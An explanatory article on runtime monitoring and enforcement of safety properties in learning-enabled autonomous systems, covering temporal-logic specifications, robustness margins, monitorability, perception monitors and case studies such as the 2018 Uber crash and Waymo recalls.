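# Runtime monitoring and enforcement of safety properties for learning-enabled autonomous systems

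## What are these systems, and why must they be checked while they run?

A learning-enabled autonomous system is a machine that acts without step-by-step human commands and uses machine learning for an essential function, such as perceiving its surroundings or controlling its movement. Robotaxis and many mobile robots are examples. Runtime monitoring uses a second program to track the machine's behavior as it operates and report whether that behavior meets stated requirements. Runtime enforcement also changes the machine's actions when a requirement is at risk of being violated. Engineers use both to supplement the proofs and tests done before release.

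### A car that must stop for a pedestrian

A driverless car moving through a car park at 3 metres per second, about 11 km/h, is an example of a learning-enabled autonomous system. A camera photographs the lane ahead, and a neural network turns each picture into a list of objects with a class and a position, such as a pedestrian 7 metres away. This object detector is a learned component, meaning that it learned to tell a person from a pillar by training on example pictures rather than by following rules an engineer wrote. A planner uses the list to choose a path and a speed, and a controller converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. The car responds, the scene changes, and the camera takes the next picture. *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* (Sifakis and Harel, 2022) puts the length of one such cycle at about a tenth of a second for safe driving. It also includes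 two functions between perception and planning, one that maintains a model of the surroundings and another that selects which goals to pursue. All of these functions draw on stored knowledge, such as how fast a given type of car can accelerate.

Some designs skip the intermediate steps and train one network to go from sensor data straight to a steering angle. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, call this the end-to-end approach and report that modular designs are more common in industry and government vehicles. The difference matters for monitoring because a monitor can read what passes between modules, such as a list of objects or a planned path, and its meaning is plain. An end-to-end network has no such intermediate outputs, so a monitor can read only the sensor data, the commands and the many neuron values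 in between.

In the modular car, one monitor might sit behind the detector and compare each object list with the previous one. Another might read speed, distance and brake commands together to check the behaviour of the whole car. An enforcer must be able to change commands, so it usually sits between the controller and the brakes. It passes on safe commands and replaces unsafe ones with braking.

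A monitor reads a trace, the time-ordered record of a system's signals or events during one run. In an invented trace for the car, the planner orders full braking once the detector reports a pedestrian within 4 metres. The brakes take half a second to respond and then slow the car by 3 metres per second every second.

| Time (s) | True distance (m) | Detector output | Speed (m/s) | Brake command |
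|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 7.0 | pedestrian at 7.1 m | 3.0 | none |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | nothing | 3.0 | none |
| 1.0 | 4.0 | nothing | 3.0 | none |
| 1.5 | 2.5 | pedestrian at 2.4 m | 3.0 | full |
| 2.0 | 1.0 | pedestrian at 1.0 m | 3.0 | full |

About 0.4 seconds after the last row, the car hits the pedestrian at 1.7 metres per second. The second column is the ground truth, meaning the true state of the world, which a simulator can supply. On a real road that column is unavailable, so the monitor must use the third.

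One requirement for the car is that it stays at least 1 metre from a pedestrian while it is moving. This is a safety property, a requirement that something bad never happens, so any violation shows in a finite part of the trace and nothing later can undo it. In this example, the car violates the requirement just after 2.0 seconds. A monitor that reports the violation at that moment is correct but too late to protect the pedestrian, because the car still needs another 1.5 metres to stop.

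An enforcer therefore has to work with a margin. At speed *v*, with response delay *t* and braking deceleration *a*, the car travels

*d* = *v* · *t* + *v*² / (2*a*) = 3 · 0.5 + 9 / 6 = 3 metres

before it stands still. To keep 1 metre clear, the enforcer must order braking at 4 metres at the latest, which in this trace means at 1.0 seconds. But an enforcer that gets its distances from the detector finds an empty lane in that row and lets the car roll on. A different monitor could have saved the run, one that checks the detector against the simple rule that a person 7 metres ahead does not vanish half a second later. It would have raised a warning at 0.5 seconds, and braking then would have stopped the car 2.5 metres short.

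Properties can also concern security or performance. A security property guards against deliberate interference, such as by requiring that the brakes obey only the car's own controller and not a device someone has plugged into its network. A performance property sets a standard of service, such as requiring the detector to deliver each object list within a tenth of a second of the picture. These kinds overlap with safety in practice, since a late object list can cause a collision just as a wrong one can.

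All such requirements assume that the car is in conditions where it is supposed to work. Engineers call these conditions, which include place, speed and weather, the operational design domain. The term comes from the car industry, and Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, trace how the European aviation regulator EASA adapted it for learned components in aircraft. They also distinguish leaving the domain from violating a safety property, since the system may perform worse outside the domain without necessarily becoming dangerous. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US accident investigators' report on a fatal crash of an Uber test car, describes one such domain. Uber restricted its tests in Tempe, Arizona, to speeds up to 45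 mph, to urban and rural roads other than highways, and to weather without heavy rain or snow. The software checked one condition itself, engaging only on routes that Uber had already mapped, while the human operator was responsible for monitoring the weather.

### One run or all runs

*A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines a monitor as "a device that reads a finite trace and yields a certain verdict". In the simplest case the verdict is yes or no, but Leucker and Schallhart argue for at least a third value, inconclusive. For example, a car that has kept its distance so far has not violated the property "distance is never below 1 metre", but it could at the next moment, so it would be too early for a monitor to report success.

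A monitor receives one trace *w* and checks whether it belongs to ⟦φ⟧, the set of all traces that satisfy a property φ. Model checking, the standard automatic method of proof, determines whether every trace that a model of the system can produce belongs to ⟦φ⟧, which is usually far harder. When nondeterministic finite automata (simple machines with finitely many states) describe the sets, testing one trace for membership takes very little memory, while testing whether one set lies inside another is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Model checking also requires a model, whereas a monitor needs only the real system's outputs and so works on a black box.

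Testing is closer to monitoring. A tester chooses inputs, runs the system on them and checks the results, and a monitor can do the checking. In operation, the inputs come from the environment instead of a tester. Leucker and Schallhart note that a monitor built into the final product can be seen as "testing forever".

Monitoring in this strict sense detects violations without changing the run, so a person or another component must act on the verdict. An enforcer acts on the verdict itself, which makes it part of the control loop, and its mistakes affect how the car moves. A false alarm that a monitor would only log can make an enforcer stop the car in moving traffic.

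These ideas come from software verification and fault-tolerant control. Around 2000, Havelund and a colleague, who had been working on model checking for Java programs, looked for something between full proof and ordinary testing. Their first tool, Java PathExplorer, altered a compiled program so that it sent out events as it ran, and a separate monitor checked those events against formulas about their order. The field took the name runtime verification from a workshop in 2001. In fault-tolerant control, Sifakis and Harel describe the Simplex architecture, which puts a system into a fail-safe state and shuts it down when a hazard is detected. They also describe a later extension in which a trusted system takes over from an untrusted one and hands control back after recovery. Machine learning introduced a new kind of untrusted component to both fields. As Ellis and colleagues recount, the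 US defence research agency DARPA set up its Assured Autonomy programme to combine proofs at design time with monitoring in operation. In Europe, the FOCETA project did similar work from 2020 to 2023. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the European Commission's record of the project, lists tools that catch object detectors' errors and tools that compute shields, enforcers that replace a learned controller's unsafe actions. The project tried its methods on automated valet parking and on a pump controller for anaesthetic drugs.

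### Why checking continues after release

The oldest methods of assurance start from a specification, and an object detector does not have a complete one. An engineer can require a controller to stay within 30 centimetres of its path, but no one can write down, for every arrangement of pixels, whether it shows a pedestrian. Dario and colleagues observe that neural networks are often used for this reason, because they can learn from examples when a full description is out of reach. Rules about the network's insides don't help either, because a condition on the value of some neuron has no interpretable connection to safety. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) still lists writing formal specifications over learned representations as an open challenge. Monitors for perception therefore rely on indirect signs. They check whether objects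 persist from one image to the next, or whether the current image is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the data on which the network was trained.

Safety can be hard to prove even when the property is clear. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) identifies two obstacles: formal reasoning about deep networks is complex, and the system's operating environment is unknown in advance. One of its case studies is an aircraft that taxis with the help of TaxiNet, a Boeing perception network, and must not stray too far from the runway's centreline. TaxiNet performs very differently in bright and dark conditions. A guarantee that assumes bright light is useful, but someone must still check that the light is bright when the aircraft taxis. Leucker and Schallhart noted in 2008 that proofs often depend on assumptions about the environment, which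 need checking at runtime. A faster prover could prove more theorems, but their assumptions would still need checking.

Sifakis and Harel are more pessimistic, and consider formal verification of global properties infeasible for whole traffic systems, in which vehicles come and go and interact in changing groups. In their example, four cars arrive together at a four-way stop, each obeys the right-of-way rule exactly, and they wait for one another indefinitely. For a single vehicle, they suggest a compromise called "relative verification", which proves the conventional parts correct on the assumption that the learned parts are correct. This seems reasonable if something checks that assumption while the vehicle runs, and a perception monitor is the obvious candidate.

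Tests don't require a model, but they cover only the situations someone thought to include. Ellis and colleagues warn that accuracy on a test set can inspire too much confidence, because it is a reliable guide to future performance only if future data resemble past data. Sifakis and Harel reject the argument that a low accident rate over a very large number of simulated miles shows a system is safe, because some miles are much more informative than others and nobody has shown how simulated miles relate to real ones.

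Conditions also change after deployment. In June 2026 Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled almost 4,000 vehicles because their software reportedly could not recognise construction zones and ramp closures on freeways (ABC7 Los Angeles, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch*, 2026). Some had driven into closed zones in San Francisco and Phoenix. In November the company filed two more recalls (Claims Journal, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*, 2026). One again concerned closed freeway lanes, where Waymo reported no collisions or injuries and was still working on a remedy. The other followed a collision that happened after a car had obeyed a police officer's directions and something then briefly blocked the officer from view. US regulators were also asking whether an earlier software update had failed to stop the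 cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights, since most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the fix. Waymo maintains that its cars cause far fewer injuries than comparable human drivers, which may well be true, but the recalls show that a large fleet keeps meeting situations its developers had not adequately covered, and that repairs need to be monitored too.

A monitor would have caught these cases only if someone had written the property "never drive in a closed lane" and the monitor could detect that a lane was closed. If the monitor relied on the same perception software that missed the closure, it would have missed the closure too.

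### What a monitor cannot do

Monitoring is lightweight because it checks only the runs that actually happen, but this is also its main weakness. *COST Action IC 1402 ArVI* (2019), the report of a European working group on runtime verification, describes it as giving precise information about actual behaviour but limited coverage. A thousand runs without a violation do not establish whether the next one will be safe. The monitor also takes memory and computing time from the machine it watches, so its designers try to process the trace piece by piece instead of storing it whole.

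Time is the other limit. Sifakis and Harel stress that detection must come early enough for the trusted system to avert the hazard, and that this requires a good understanding of how the machine moves. The Uber crash shows how much can go wrong within a few seconds. On the evening of 18 March 2018 the test car, a modified Volvo, was travelling at about 44 mph when its radar first detected a woman pushing a bicycle across the road, 5.6 seconds before impact. The NTSB reconstructed what followed from the car's own trace:

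- At 5.2 seconds before impact the software classified her as an unknown object, and at 4.2 seconds as a vehicle.
- Between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds the classification switched back and forth between those two, and at 2.6 seconds it became a bicycle.
- At 1.5 seconds she was an unknown object again. At 1.2 seconds she was a bicycle, now squarely in the car's path, and the software registered an emergency.

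Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never determined that she was crossing. When it detected the emergency, roughly 22 metres remained, but the car needed about 27 metres to stop at 7 metres per second squared, the maximum braking Uber allowed the system. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking so that the software could verify the hazard or the operator could take over. The operator was looking at her phone, which the NTSB judged the probable cause of the crash. The system sounded an alert and began slowing the car gently 0.2 seconds before impact. The car struck the woman at 39 mph, killing her.

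A monitor checking the property "a tracked object keeps its class" could have raised a warning 4.2 seconds and about 80 metres before impact. Developers might not have let it control the brakes, however, because classifications also change when nothing is wrong, and a car that braked hard at every change would endanger the traffic behind it. Uber told investigators that it had introduced the one-second pause, during which the car travelled about 19 metres, out of concern about false alarms. It had also switched off an independent safeguard, Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, and restored it only after the crash.

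## How does a written requirement become a monitor?

An engineer rewrites the requirement as a formula, and a tool automatically compiles the formula into a program that reads the trace. The engineer's step is harder to check than the tool's because an English sentence usually leaves out details that a program needs.

### From a sentence to a formula

A home robot that warns people about an open front door is a simple case. Ulus (2026), in *Reelay*, a paper on a monitoring tool of that name, starts from the requirement that the robot issue a warning if the door remains open for at least five minutes. A direct translation is

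(H[0,5] open ∧ ¬suppressed) → warn

where H[0,5] means "at every moment of the last five minutes", ∧ is "and", ¬ is "not" and → is "implies". The *suppressed* flag mutes repeat warnings. A robot that warned all day long would satisfy this formula, because nothing in it restricts warnings while the door is shut. People tend to read "if" in such a sentence as "if and only if", so Ulus adds two formulas that allow a warning only when the door has been open for five minutes and the flag is off.

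Now take a requirement for the driverless car in the car park: whenever a pedestrian is nearer than 6 m, speed falls below 0.5 m/s within 1 s. With *d* for the distance to the nearest pedestrian and *v* for the car's speed, it becomes

G (*d* < 6 → F[0,1] *v* < 0.5)

G means "always" and F[0,1] means "at some moment within the next second". This formula lets the car dip below 0.5 m/s and speed up again, as long as it dips once in every second that the pedestrian is near. An engineer who wants the car to stay slow could instead write G (H[0,1] *d* < 6 → *v* < 0.5), which means that if the pedestrian has been near for the whole of the past second, the car is slow now. Both formulas are fair readings of the sentence, but they produce different monitors.

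Specialists run into the same difficulty. *Formal Specification for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng et al., 2022), a paper from the FOCETA project, pairs English rules for automated valet parking with formulas. One English rule is that if the car is not stopped, it has not sensed a red light within the last second. The formula beside it instead forbids the car from moving if it sensed a red light *more* than a second ago and has not stopped since. The formula gives the car one second to stop, while the English rule requires it to be stationary already when it senses the light. The formula is probably the intended rule, but a programmer working from the English would have built a different monitor.

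### Verdicts on an unfinished run

The formulas above belong to the family of temporal logics. The oldest in common use is linear temporal logic (LTL), which combines yes-or-no facts with the operators "always" (G), "eventually" (F), "next" (X) and "until" (U). LTL formulas describe infinite traces, so Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, define a monitor's three verdicts by how the trace could continue. For a formula φ and the finite trace so far, the verdict is

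- **true** if every infinite continuation of the trace satisfies φ,
- **false** if no continuation satisfies φ,
- **undecided** otherwise.

A verdict of true or false is final. The only final verdict a monitor can reach on the rule about keeping 1 metre clear is false, and the only one it can reach on "the car eventually reaches its parking space" is true.

A monitor can't always work out the verdict on a formula from the verdicts on its parts. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) gives the example "eventually *a*, or eventually not *a*". Before the run starts, each half is undecided, but the whole is already true because *a* must either hold or not hold at the first step. In "eventually *b*, or eventually not *c*", both halves are also undecided, but so is the whole. Bauer and his co-authors concluded that the three verdicts couldn't be defined part by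 part. Amjad and colleagues found a way to do it. They give each formula two sets of traces, those that settle it as true and those that settle it as false, and these sets can be combined even when the verdicts alone can't.

They also proved the correctness of a popular way to run such a monitor, called formula progression. After each step, the monitor rewrites the formula into what remains to be satisfied. For example, suppose the rule is G (near → X slow), meaning that whenever a pedestrian is near, the car is slow at the next step. After a step in which a pedestrian is near, the remaining formula is

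slow ∧ G (near → X slow)

If the car is not slow at the next step, this reduces to false and the monitor raises an alarm. The method gives exactly the three verdicts above if the rewriting program recognises every formula that has become certain or impossible. Other tools translate the formula into a finite automaton in advance, so that at runtime each event only moves the automaton from one state to the next.

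### Any number of pedestrians or messages

LTL works with a fixed list of facts, but a car park can contain any number of pedestrians and a car's internal network carries an endless stream of messages. First-order logic handles this with variables and the quantifiers "for all" (∀) and "there exists" (∃). The tool DejaVu, which Havelund, Peled and Ulus describe in *First Order Temporal Logic Monitoring with BDDs*, monitors first-order formulas about the past. For example, an engineer could require that the planner never forget a pedestrian who is still in the lane:

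∀*p* (drop(*p*) → (¬enter(*p*) S leave(*p*)))

S means "since". The planner may drop pedestrian *p* only if *p* has left the lane and not re-entered it since. A detector that loses a pedestrian in mid-lane causes a violation at that step, as long as a tracker gives each pedestrian an identity.

Formulas about the past suit monitors because they never depend on what happens next. They also need little memory, thanks to the identity

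φ S ψ = ψ ∨ (φ ∧ Y(φ S ψ))

where ∨ is "or" and Y means "at the previous step". The monitor can update its answer from the current events and the previous answer, without storing the trace. With variables, the answer is no longer a single yes or no but the set of pedestrians for whom the formula holds. DejaVu numbers the values as they appear and stores each set as a binary decision diagram (BDD), a compact graph of yes-or-no questions about the digits of those numbers. If values *a*, *b* and *c* have the codes 000, 001 and 010, the set {*a*, *c*} needs only two questions: is the first digit 0, and is the last digit 0? Negation is cheap too, since the tool just swaps the "yes" and "no" ends of the graph, and the result automatically includes values that have not appeared yet.

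According to *Efficient runtime verification of first order temporal properties*, monitoring a property without variables takes a fixed amount of memory, but with variables the number of stored values may grow without limit as the run gets longer. *BDDs on the run* describes an extension of DejaVu that discards values once they can no longer affect the verdict, which matters for a car that runs all day.

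The same logic can express a security property. To make sure that the brakes obey only the car's own controller, an engineer could number the brake messages and require

∀*m* (accept(*m*) → Y(¬accept(*m*) S send(*m*)))

The brakes may accept message *m* only if the controller sent it earlier and the brakes have not accepted it since. The pattern comes from Havelund and colleagues' rule that a program may close a file only if it opened the file earlier and has not closed it since. The brake rule catches forged messages and genuine ones that an attacker replays, but not messages from a controller that an attacker has taken over, because the controller did send those.

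Performance properties need a clock. Schirmer, Torens and colleagues, in *A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems*, give the aviation example that a lidar, a laser distance sensor, must produce a value each second. For the car's detector, the requirement of an object list within a tenth of a second of each picture could be

G (picture → F[0,0.1] list)

This formula can miss late lists. If the camera takes ten pictures a second and every list arrives 0.12 seconds after its picture, each picture except the first still has a list in its window, but that list belongs to the previous picture. Numbering the pictures and lists fixes this by requiring each picture's own list to arrive within 0.1 seconds: G ∀*n* (picture(*n*) → F[0,0.1] list(*n*)).

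### How far the car is from a violation

A yes-or-no verdict does not distinguish a car that stops with metres to spare from one that barely stops in time. Signal temporal logic (STL) works with real-valued signals such as distance and speed, and it gives each formula a margin as well as a verdict. The margin is positive when the trace satisfies the formula and negative when it violates it. The literature calls it "robustness". Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković (2025), in *RTAMT*, present a tool that computes it, for use with robots and with simulation software. Writing ρ(φ, *t*) for the margin of φ at time *t*, the rules are:

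- ρ(*x* > *c*, *t*) = *x*(*t*) − *c*, and ρ(*x* < *c*, *t*) = *c* − *x*(*t*)
- ρ(¬φ, *t*) = −ρ(φ, *t*)
- ρ(φ ∧ ψ, *t*) = min(ρ(φ, *t*), ρ(ψ, *t*))
- ρ(φ ∨ ψ, *t*) = max(ρ(φ, *t*), ρ(ψ, *t*))
- ρ(φ → ψ, *t*) = max(−ρ(φ, *t*), ρ(ψ, *t*))
- ρ(F[*a*,*b*] φ, *t*) = the largest ρ(φ, *t*′) for *t*′ between *t* + *a* and *t* + *b*
- ρ(G[*a*,*b*] φ, *t*) = the smallest ρ(φ, *t*′) over the same interval
- ρ(φ U[*a*,*b*] ψ, *t*) = the largest value, over *t*′ in that interval, of min(ρ(ψ, *t*′), the smallest ρ(φ, *t*″) for *t* ≤ *t*″ < *t*′)

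As an example, the requirement G (*d* < 6 → F[0,1] *v* < 0.5) can be checked on a run sampled every half second, after which the car stays at 0.2 m/s. By the rule for implication, the margin at each sample is the larger of *d* − 6 and the highest value of 0.5 − *v* over the following second.

| Time (s) | *d* (m) | *v* (m/s) | *d* − 6 | Best 0.5 − *v* within 1 s | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
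| 0.0 | 9 | 2.8 | 3 | −1.5 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 2.8 | 1 | −0.3 | 1 |
| 1.0 | 5 | 2.0 | −1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 1.5 | 4 | 0.8 | −2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2.0 | 3.5 | 0.2 | −2.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

"Always" takes the smallest value, so the margin of the whole run is 0.3. The car satisfies the rule and would still satisfy it if every reading were off by less than 0.3. Because the margin measures how close a run came to failing, simulation tools can use it to steer their search towards failures.

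The third row also shows why a verdict may have to wait. The pedestrian comes within 6 metres at 1.0 seconds. Half a second later the best value so far is −0.3, and only at 2.0 seconds, when the speed reaches 0.2 m/s, does the monitor have the value 0.3. RTAMT deals with this by postponing the evaluation until all the necessary samples are in. It rewrites the inner formula as one about the past,

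P[1,1] (*d* < 6) → P[0,1] (*v* < 0.5)

where P means "at some moment in the past", so that P[1,1] means exactly one second ago. Yamaguchi and colleagues call this step pastification. The delay is the sum of the nested deadlines, so a formula with an open-ended "eventually" inside it cannot be treated this way. For a test log, a second's delay is harmless. For an enforcer it may be too long, since the car can travel 2 metres in that time, and it needs either a rule about the present or a prediction of the margin.

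The 0.3 is also misleading because the calculation compares metres with metres per second. If the car logged its speed in km/h, the speed values would grow by a factor of 3.6. The 0.3 would become 1.08, and the smallest margin for the same run would be the 1 in the second row, which is a distance instead of a speed. The verdict would not change, because changing units does not change signs, but anyone comparing margins between runs or rules would be misled.

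The usual remedy is to divide each quantity by a scale that makes the numbers comparable. If distance readings are typically off by 0.5 metres and speed readings by 0.1 m/s, dividing by these errors gives margins of 6, 2, 3, 3 and 3, so the run's margin is 2. This means that at 0.5 seconds the car was two typical measurement errors from a violation, because a pedestrian just under 6 metres away would already have triggered the rule, and the car was still doing 0.8 m/s a second later.

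In the first two rows, the car satisfies the rule only because no pedestrian is near. Engineers call this vacuous satisfaction, and the ordinary margin does not distinguish it from good braking. Yamaguchi and colleagues therefore also support a version of STL in which the engineer marks each signal as an input or an output. The margin then measures only how far the outputs are from failing, and it is infinite when the inputs never trigger the rule. With distance as the input and speed as the output, the margins in the first two rows become infinite and the run's margin is 0.3 m/s, regardless of the unit used for distance. This margin seems better for judging the brakes, although distance isn't purely an input because it also depends on the car's speed.

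Computing time is rarely the obstacle for a single rule. Ulus, who develops Reelay, timed it against RTAMT's Python interface on logs of about a million messages. On one type of rule, RTAMT took 15 microseconds per message with a time window of 10 steps and 144 with a window of 1,000, while Reelay's Python version took about 2.6 with both. All of these times are far below the tenth of a second that a car has for one control cycle. However, RTAMT timed out on the benchmark's response rules, which require one event to follow another within a set time.

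### What one finite trace cannot settle

For some formulas, no monitor can ever reach a verdict. One example is G F scan, the requirement that the lidar keep producing scans for ever. After any finite trace, the lidar might continue or might stop, so the verdict stays undecided however long the monitor waits. *Monitorable* properties are those that always leave a verdict within reach. If *L* is the set of traces that satisfy the property, *Monitoring Second-Order Hyperproperties* (2024) defines this as

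∀*u* ∃*v* : (∀*w* : *uvw* ∈ *L*) or (∀*w* : *uvw* ∉ *L*)

In words, every finite trace *u* has some continuation *v* after which nothing that follows can change the answer.

"Every request is eventually granted" fails this test too. Bensalem and colleagues add a deadline, such as 10 milliseconds, which turns the requirement into a safety property. The new property is stricter, because a grant after 11 milliseconds violates it, but an unlimited wait was probably never acceptable for a car or a pump. Engineers can also avoid the problem by choosing a monitorable form from the start. *Towards Machine Learning Enhanced LTL Monitoring*, by Geatti, Montanari and Saccomanno, notes that every formula consisting of "always" or "eventually" followed by a statement about the past is monitorable.

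The definition requires only that "a definitive verdict may eventually be reached" (lecture notes *Runtime Verification*, 2026), not that one will be. For example, "the car never hits anyone" is monitorable, but if a car drives safely for ten years, its monitor will return "undecided" for all ten.

A monitor that watches a single run cannot check some other properties, because they concern more than one run. Suppose a robotaxi's radio messages to nearby cars must not reveal where its passenger is going. No single trace can violate this requirement, because the car might have sent the same messages for every destination. The violation appears only when two runs with the same traffic but different destinations produce different messages. Researchers call such requirements hyperproperties. A monitor for them may store traces and compare each new one with the earlier ones. Two conflicting traces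 prove a leak, but a monitor can't rule one out however many traces match, because the next might conflict. Such checks are much easier in simulation, where a tester can replay the same traffic with a new destination.

### Rules about what a camera sees

All of these formulas depend on facts such as "a pedestrian is near", and in a learning-enabled system those facts come from a neural network. Bensalem and colleagues write their rules about the objects a network reports rather than about its neurons. Their basic rule for the valet parking car requires the detector to report every pedestrian within a given range at close to the pedestrian's true position. Another rule allows at most one miss in a given number of images. Both rules compare the detector's output with the ground truth, so they can be used only in simulation.

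On the road, a monitor can check whether the detector's reports are consistent with one another. Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues (2021), in *PerceMon*, built a monitor for a logic whose formulas can refer to any number of objects in an image, to their class and the detector's confidence, and to their bounding boxes, the rectangles that the detector draws around them. Formulas can also compare the areas and overlaps of boxes in different images. They give two examples:

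- If the detector reports an object with confidence above 0.8, well away from the edges of the image, it must have reported the same object in the previous image with confidence above 0.7.
- An object's box must overlap its box in the previous image by at least 30%.

The edge condition in the first rule prevents false alarms about objects that have just come into view. The second rule's formula is wrong as printed. It requires the previous image to contain *some* object for which "if it is the same object, the boxes overlap" is true. Any different object makes that statement true, so the rule always holds when the previous image contains two or more objects. Changing "some object" to "every object" would fix it.

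Balakrishnan and colleagues ran the monitor in the driving simulator CARLA, on scenes such as a cyclist crossing a dark road and a half-hidden pedestrian stepping out. They measured its speed but not how many detector errors it caught. Checking each rule took about 7 microseconds per image with two objects in view, and 0.5 to 0.6 milliseconds with ten. That is fast enough for a car, but the time grows exponentially with the number of objects a rule refers to at once, so rules relating three or four objects could be too slow in a crowded scene.

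### Rules over learned representations

Some concepts are hard to express with boxes, such as whether a robot's gripper is holding an object. An engineer could train another classifier for each concept, but every classifier adds errors. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* proposes using a pretrained network's internal representation of each picture directly. This representation, called an embedding, is a long list of numbers, and similar scenes tend to get similar lists. The engineer supplies reference pictures of the concept, and a basic statement in embedding temporal logic (ETL) is true when the current embedding lies within a distance ε of the nearest reference embedding. The usual operators combine such statements into formulas like "first grasp, then place".

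The margin works as in STL. In one example, the gripper must never grasp the object, and ε is 0.409. Over four images, the distance from the reference pictures of an empty gripper rises from 0.327 to 0.374, 0.403 and then 0.427. The last value exceeds ε, so the margin is about −0.02 and the monitor reports a violation at the image in which the gripper grasps the object.

Much depends on ε. One way to set it is to maximise the F1 score on labelled runs. F1 combines precision, the share of reports that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases that the monitor reports, and a perfect score is 1. The other way gives a statistical guarantee. For each of *n* labelled runs, the engineer notes the largest distance at which the concept was truly present, and then sets ε to the *k*-th smallest of these values, with

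*k* = ⌈(1 − α)(*n* + 1)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 40 runs and α = 0.1, this is the 37th smallest. The monitor will then recognise the concept in every image where it is present, with a probability of at least 90% for each new run. This holds only if new runs resemble the labelled ones, which is least certain in the unfamiliar conditions where a monitor matters most. The guarantee also covers only missed cases, so it helps when the concept is a hazard. If the concept is "the object is safely in the box", the dangerous error is a false report of success, and a more generous ε makes that more likely.

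The first experiment used 100 simulated runs of a small car steering between goals and an obstacle. For reaching a goal, the best-F1 threshold gave a precision of 0.87 and a recall of 0.83, while the safety-oriented guaranteed threshold gave 0.79 and 0.93. For the zone around the obstacle, the guaranteed threshold did not improve recall, which was 0.92 compared with 0.94 for the best-F1 threshold. The monitor also got the order of two goals right in every test run.

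Simulated robot arms were harder. The table gives F1 scores for ETL with the best-F1 threshold and for two earlier methods, which learn what successful runs look like and flag deviations.

| Task | ETL | logpZO | PCA-kmeans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 0.897 | 0.844 | 0.852 |
| Sorting blocks | 0.593 | 0.534 | 0.585 |
| Picking and placing an object | 0.961 | 0.992 | 0.815 |
| Average | 0.817 | 0.790 | 0.751 |

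ETL's lead is modest, and with the guaranteed threshold its average falls to 0.789, level with logpZO. In five recordings of real robots, ETL averaged 0.81, against 0.39 for Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model that answered questions about the images. Qwen2-VL dates from 2024 and the version used had only two billion parameters, so the comparison is weak evidence about current models. It still scored higher than ETL on the longest task, a chain of four steps. ETL works when the network places different situations far apart, which an engineer cannot easily check in advance. Its clearest advantage over the earlier methods is that it can express an order of events.

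### Formulas drafted by language models

Many engineering teams lack the expertise to write formulas, but language models can now produce a first draft. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, argue that engineers should treat such drafts as hypotheses. They recommend checking each draft for correct syntax, consistent types (so that it does not compare a speed with an object's class), satisfiability (whether any trace could fulfil it), traceability to a written requirement, and agreement with the system's observed behaviour. If a check fails, the result goes back to the model for another attempt.

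They also advise against letting the language model write the final code. Their example is a system called TARGET, in which a language model translates traffic regulations into a small, purpose-built intermediate language. Conventional software checks the translation against that language's rules, then generates driving scenarios for testing from it. A reviewer can therefore trace each scenario back to the regulation behind it.

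Mistakes published by human specialists suggest what these checks would catch. One of Bensalem and colleagues' formulas for an anaesthetic pump is meant to describe how the drug concentration rises during an injection. As printed, it puts the concentration at its final level when the injection starts and then has it fall. Comparing the formula with recorded data would expose the error immediately.

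The faulty overlap rule in PerceMon would pass all five checks. Its syntax and types are correct, it is satisfiable, it corresponds to a written requirement, and it agrees with almost any recorded drive because it can rarely be violated. To find the mistake, someone would have to ask for a trace that violates the rule. A solver could produce a violating trace with one pedestrian in view but not with two, and an engineer who asked for both would see that something was wrong.

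## How can a monitor tell that a neural network has misperceived?

A monitor in operation has no ground truth, so it can only look for indirect signs that an object detector is wrong. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) point out in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* that runtime verification normally treats the measured state as the ground truth. This works for checking a speed limit, because a wheel sensor is accurate enough, but no simple sensor reports whether there is a pedestrian in the lane.

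A detector can miss an object, report one that does not exist, assign the wrong class or get the size wrong. Cheng and colleagues list four ways to catch such errors. A monitor can compare the output with data from another sensor, with knowledge about the world or with earlier outputs, or it can examine how the network produced the output. Missed objects are the hardest errors to catch because there is no detection to check. When the detector in the car park misses the pedestrian, it returns the same empty list as it would for an empty lane.

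### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Dario and colleagues studied a network that finds the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft. They distinguish three questions that are easy to confuse: whether an input is outside the operational design domain, whether it is out-of-distribution, and whether the network's output is wrong. This network's domain is a cone of approach positions with limits on the aircraft's attitude, including a maximum roll of 10 degrees. A picture taken at 15 degrees of roll is outside the domain, even if it looks ordinary and the network finds the runway. Training data can be outside the domain too. When Dario and colleagues checked a public set of 12,212 training pictures, only about 64% met their conditions, and they removed the rest.

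For the question of wrong outputs, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define the scope of a network *f* as the set of inputs that it gets right:

*D* = { *x* : *f*(*x*) = Ω(*x*) }

where Ω(*x*) is the true answer. They illustrate the difference from familiarity with a network that sorts small pictures into classes such as cat, frog and truck. It was right on 93.7% of ordinary test pictures. As the researchers increased the brightness in three steps, its accuracy fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. Yet it still recognised one cat at the most extreme brightness, and it misclassified a frog in a picture that nobody had altered. It is also unclear at which step the pictures become out-of-distribution, since the network still gets four in five right after the first.

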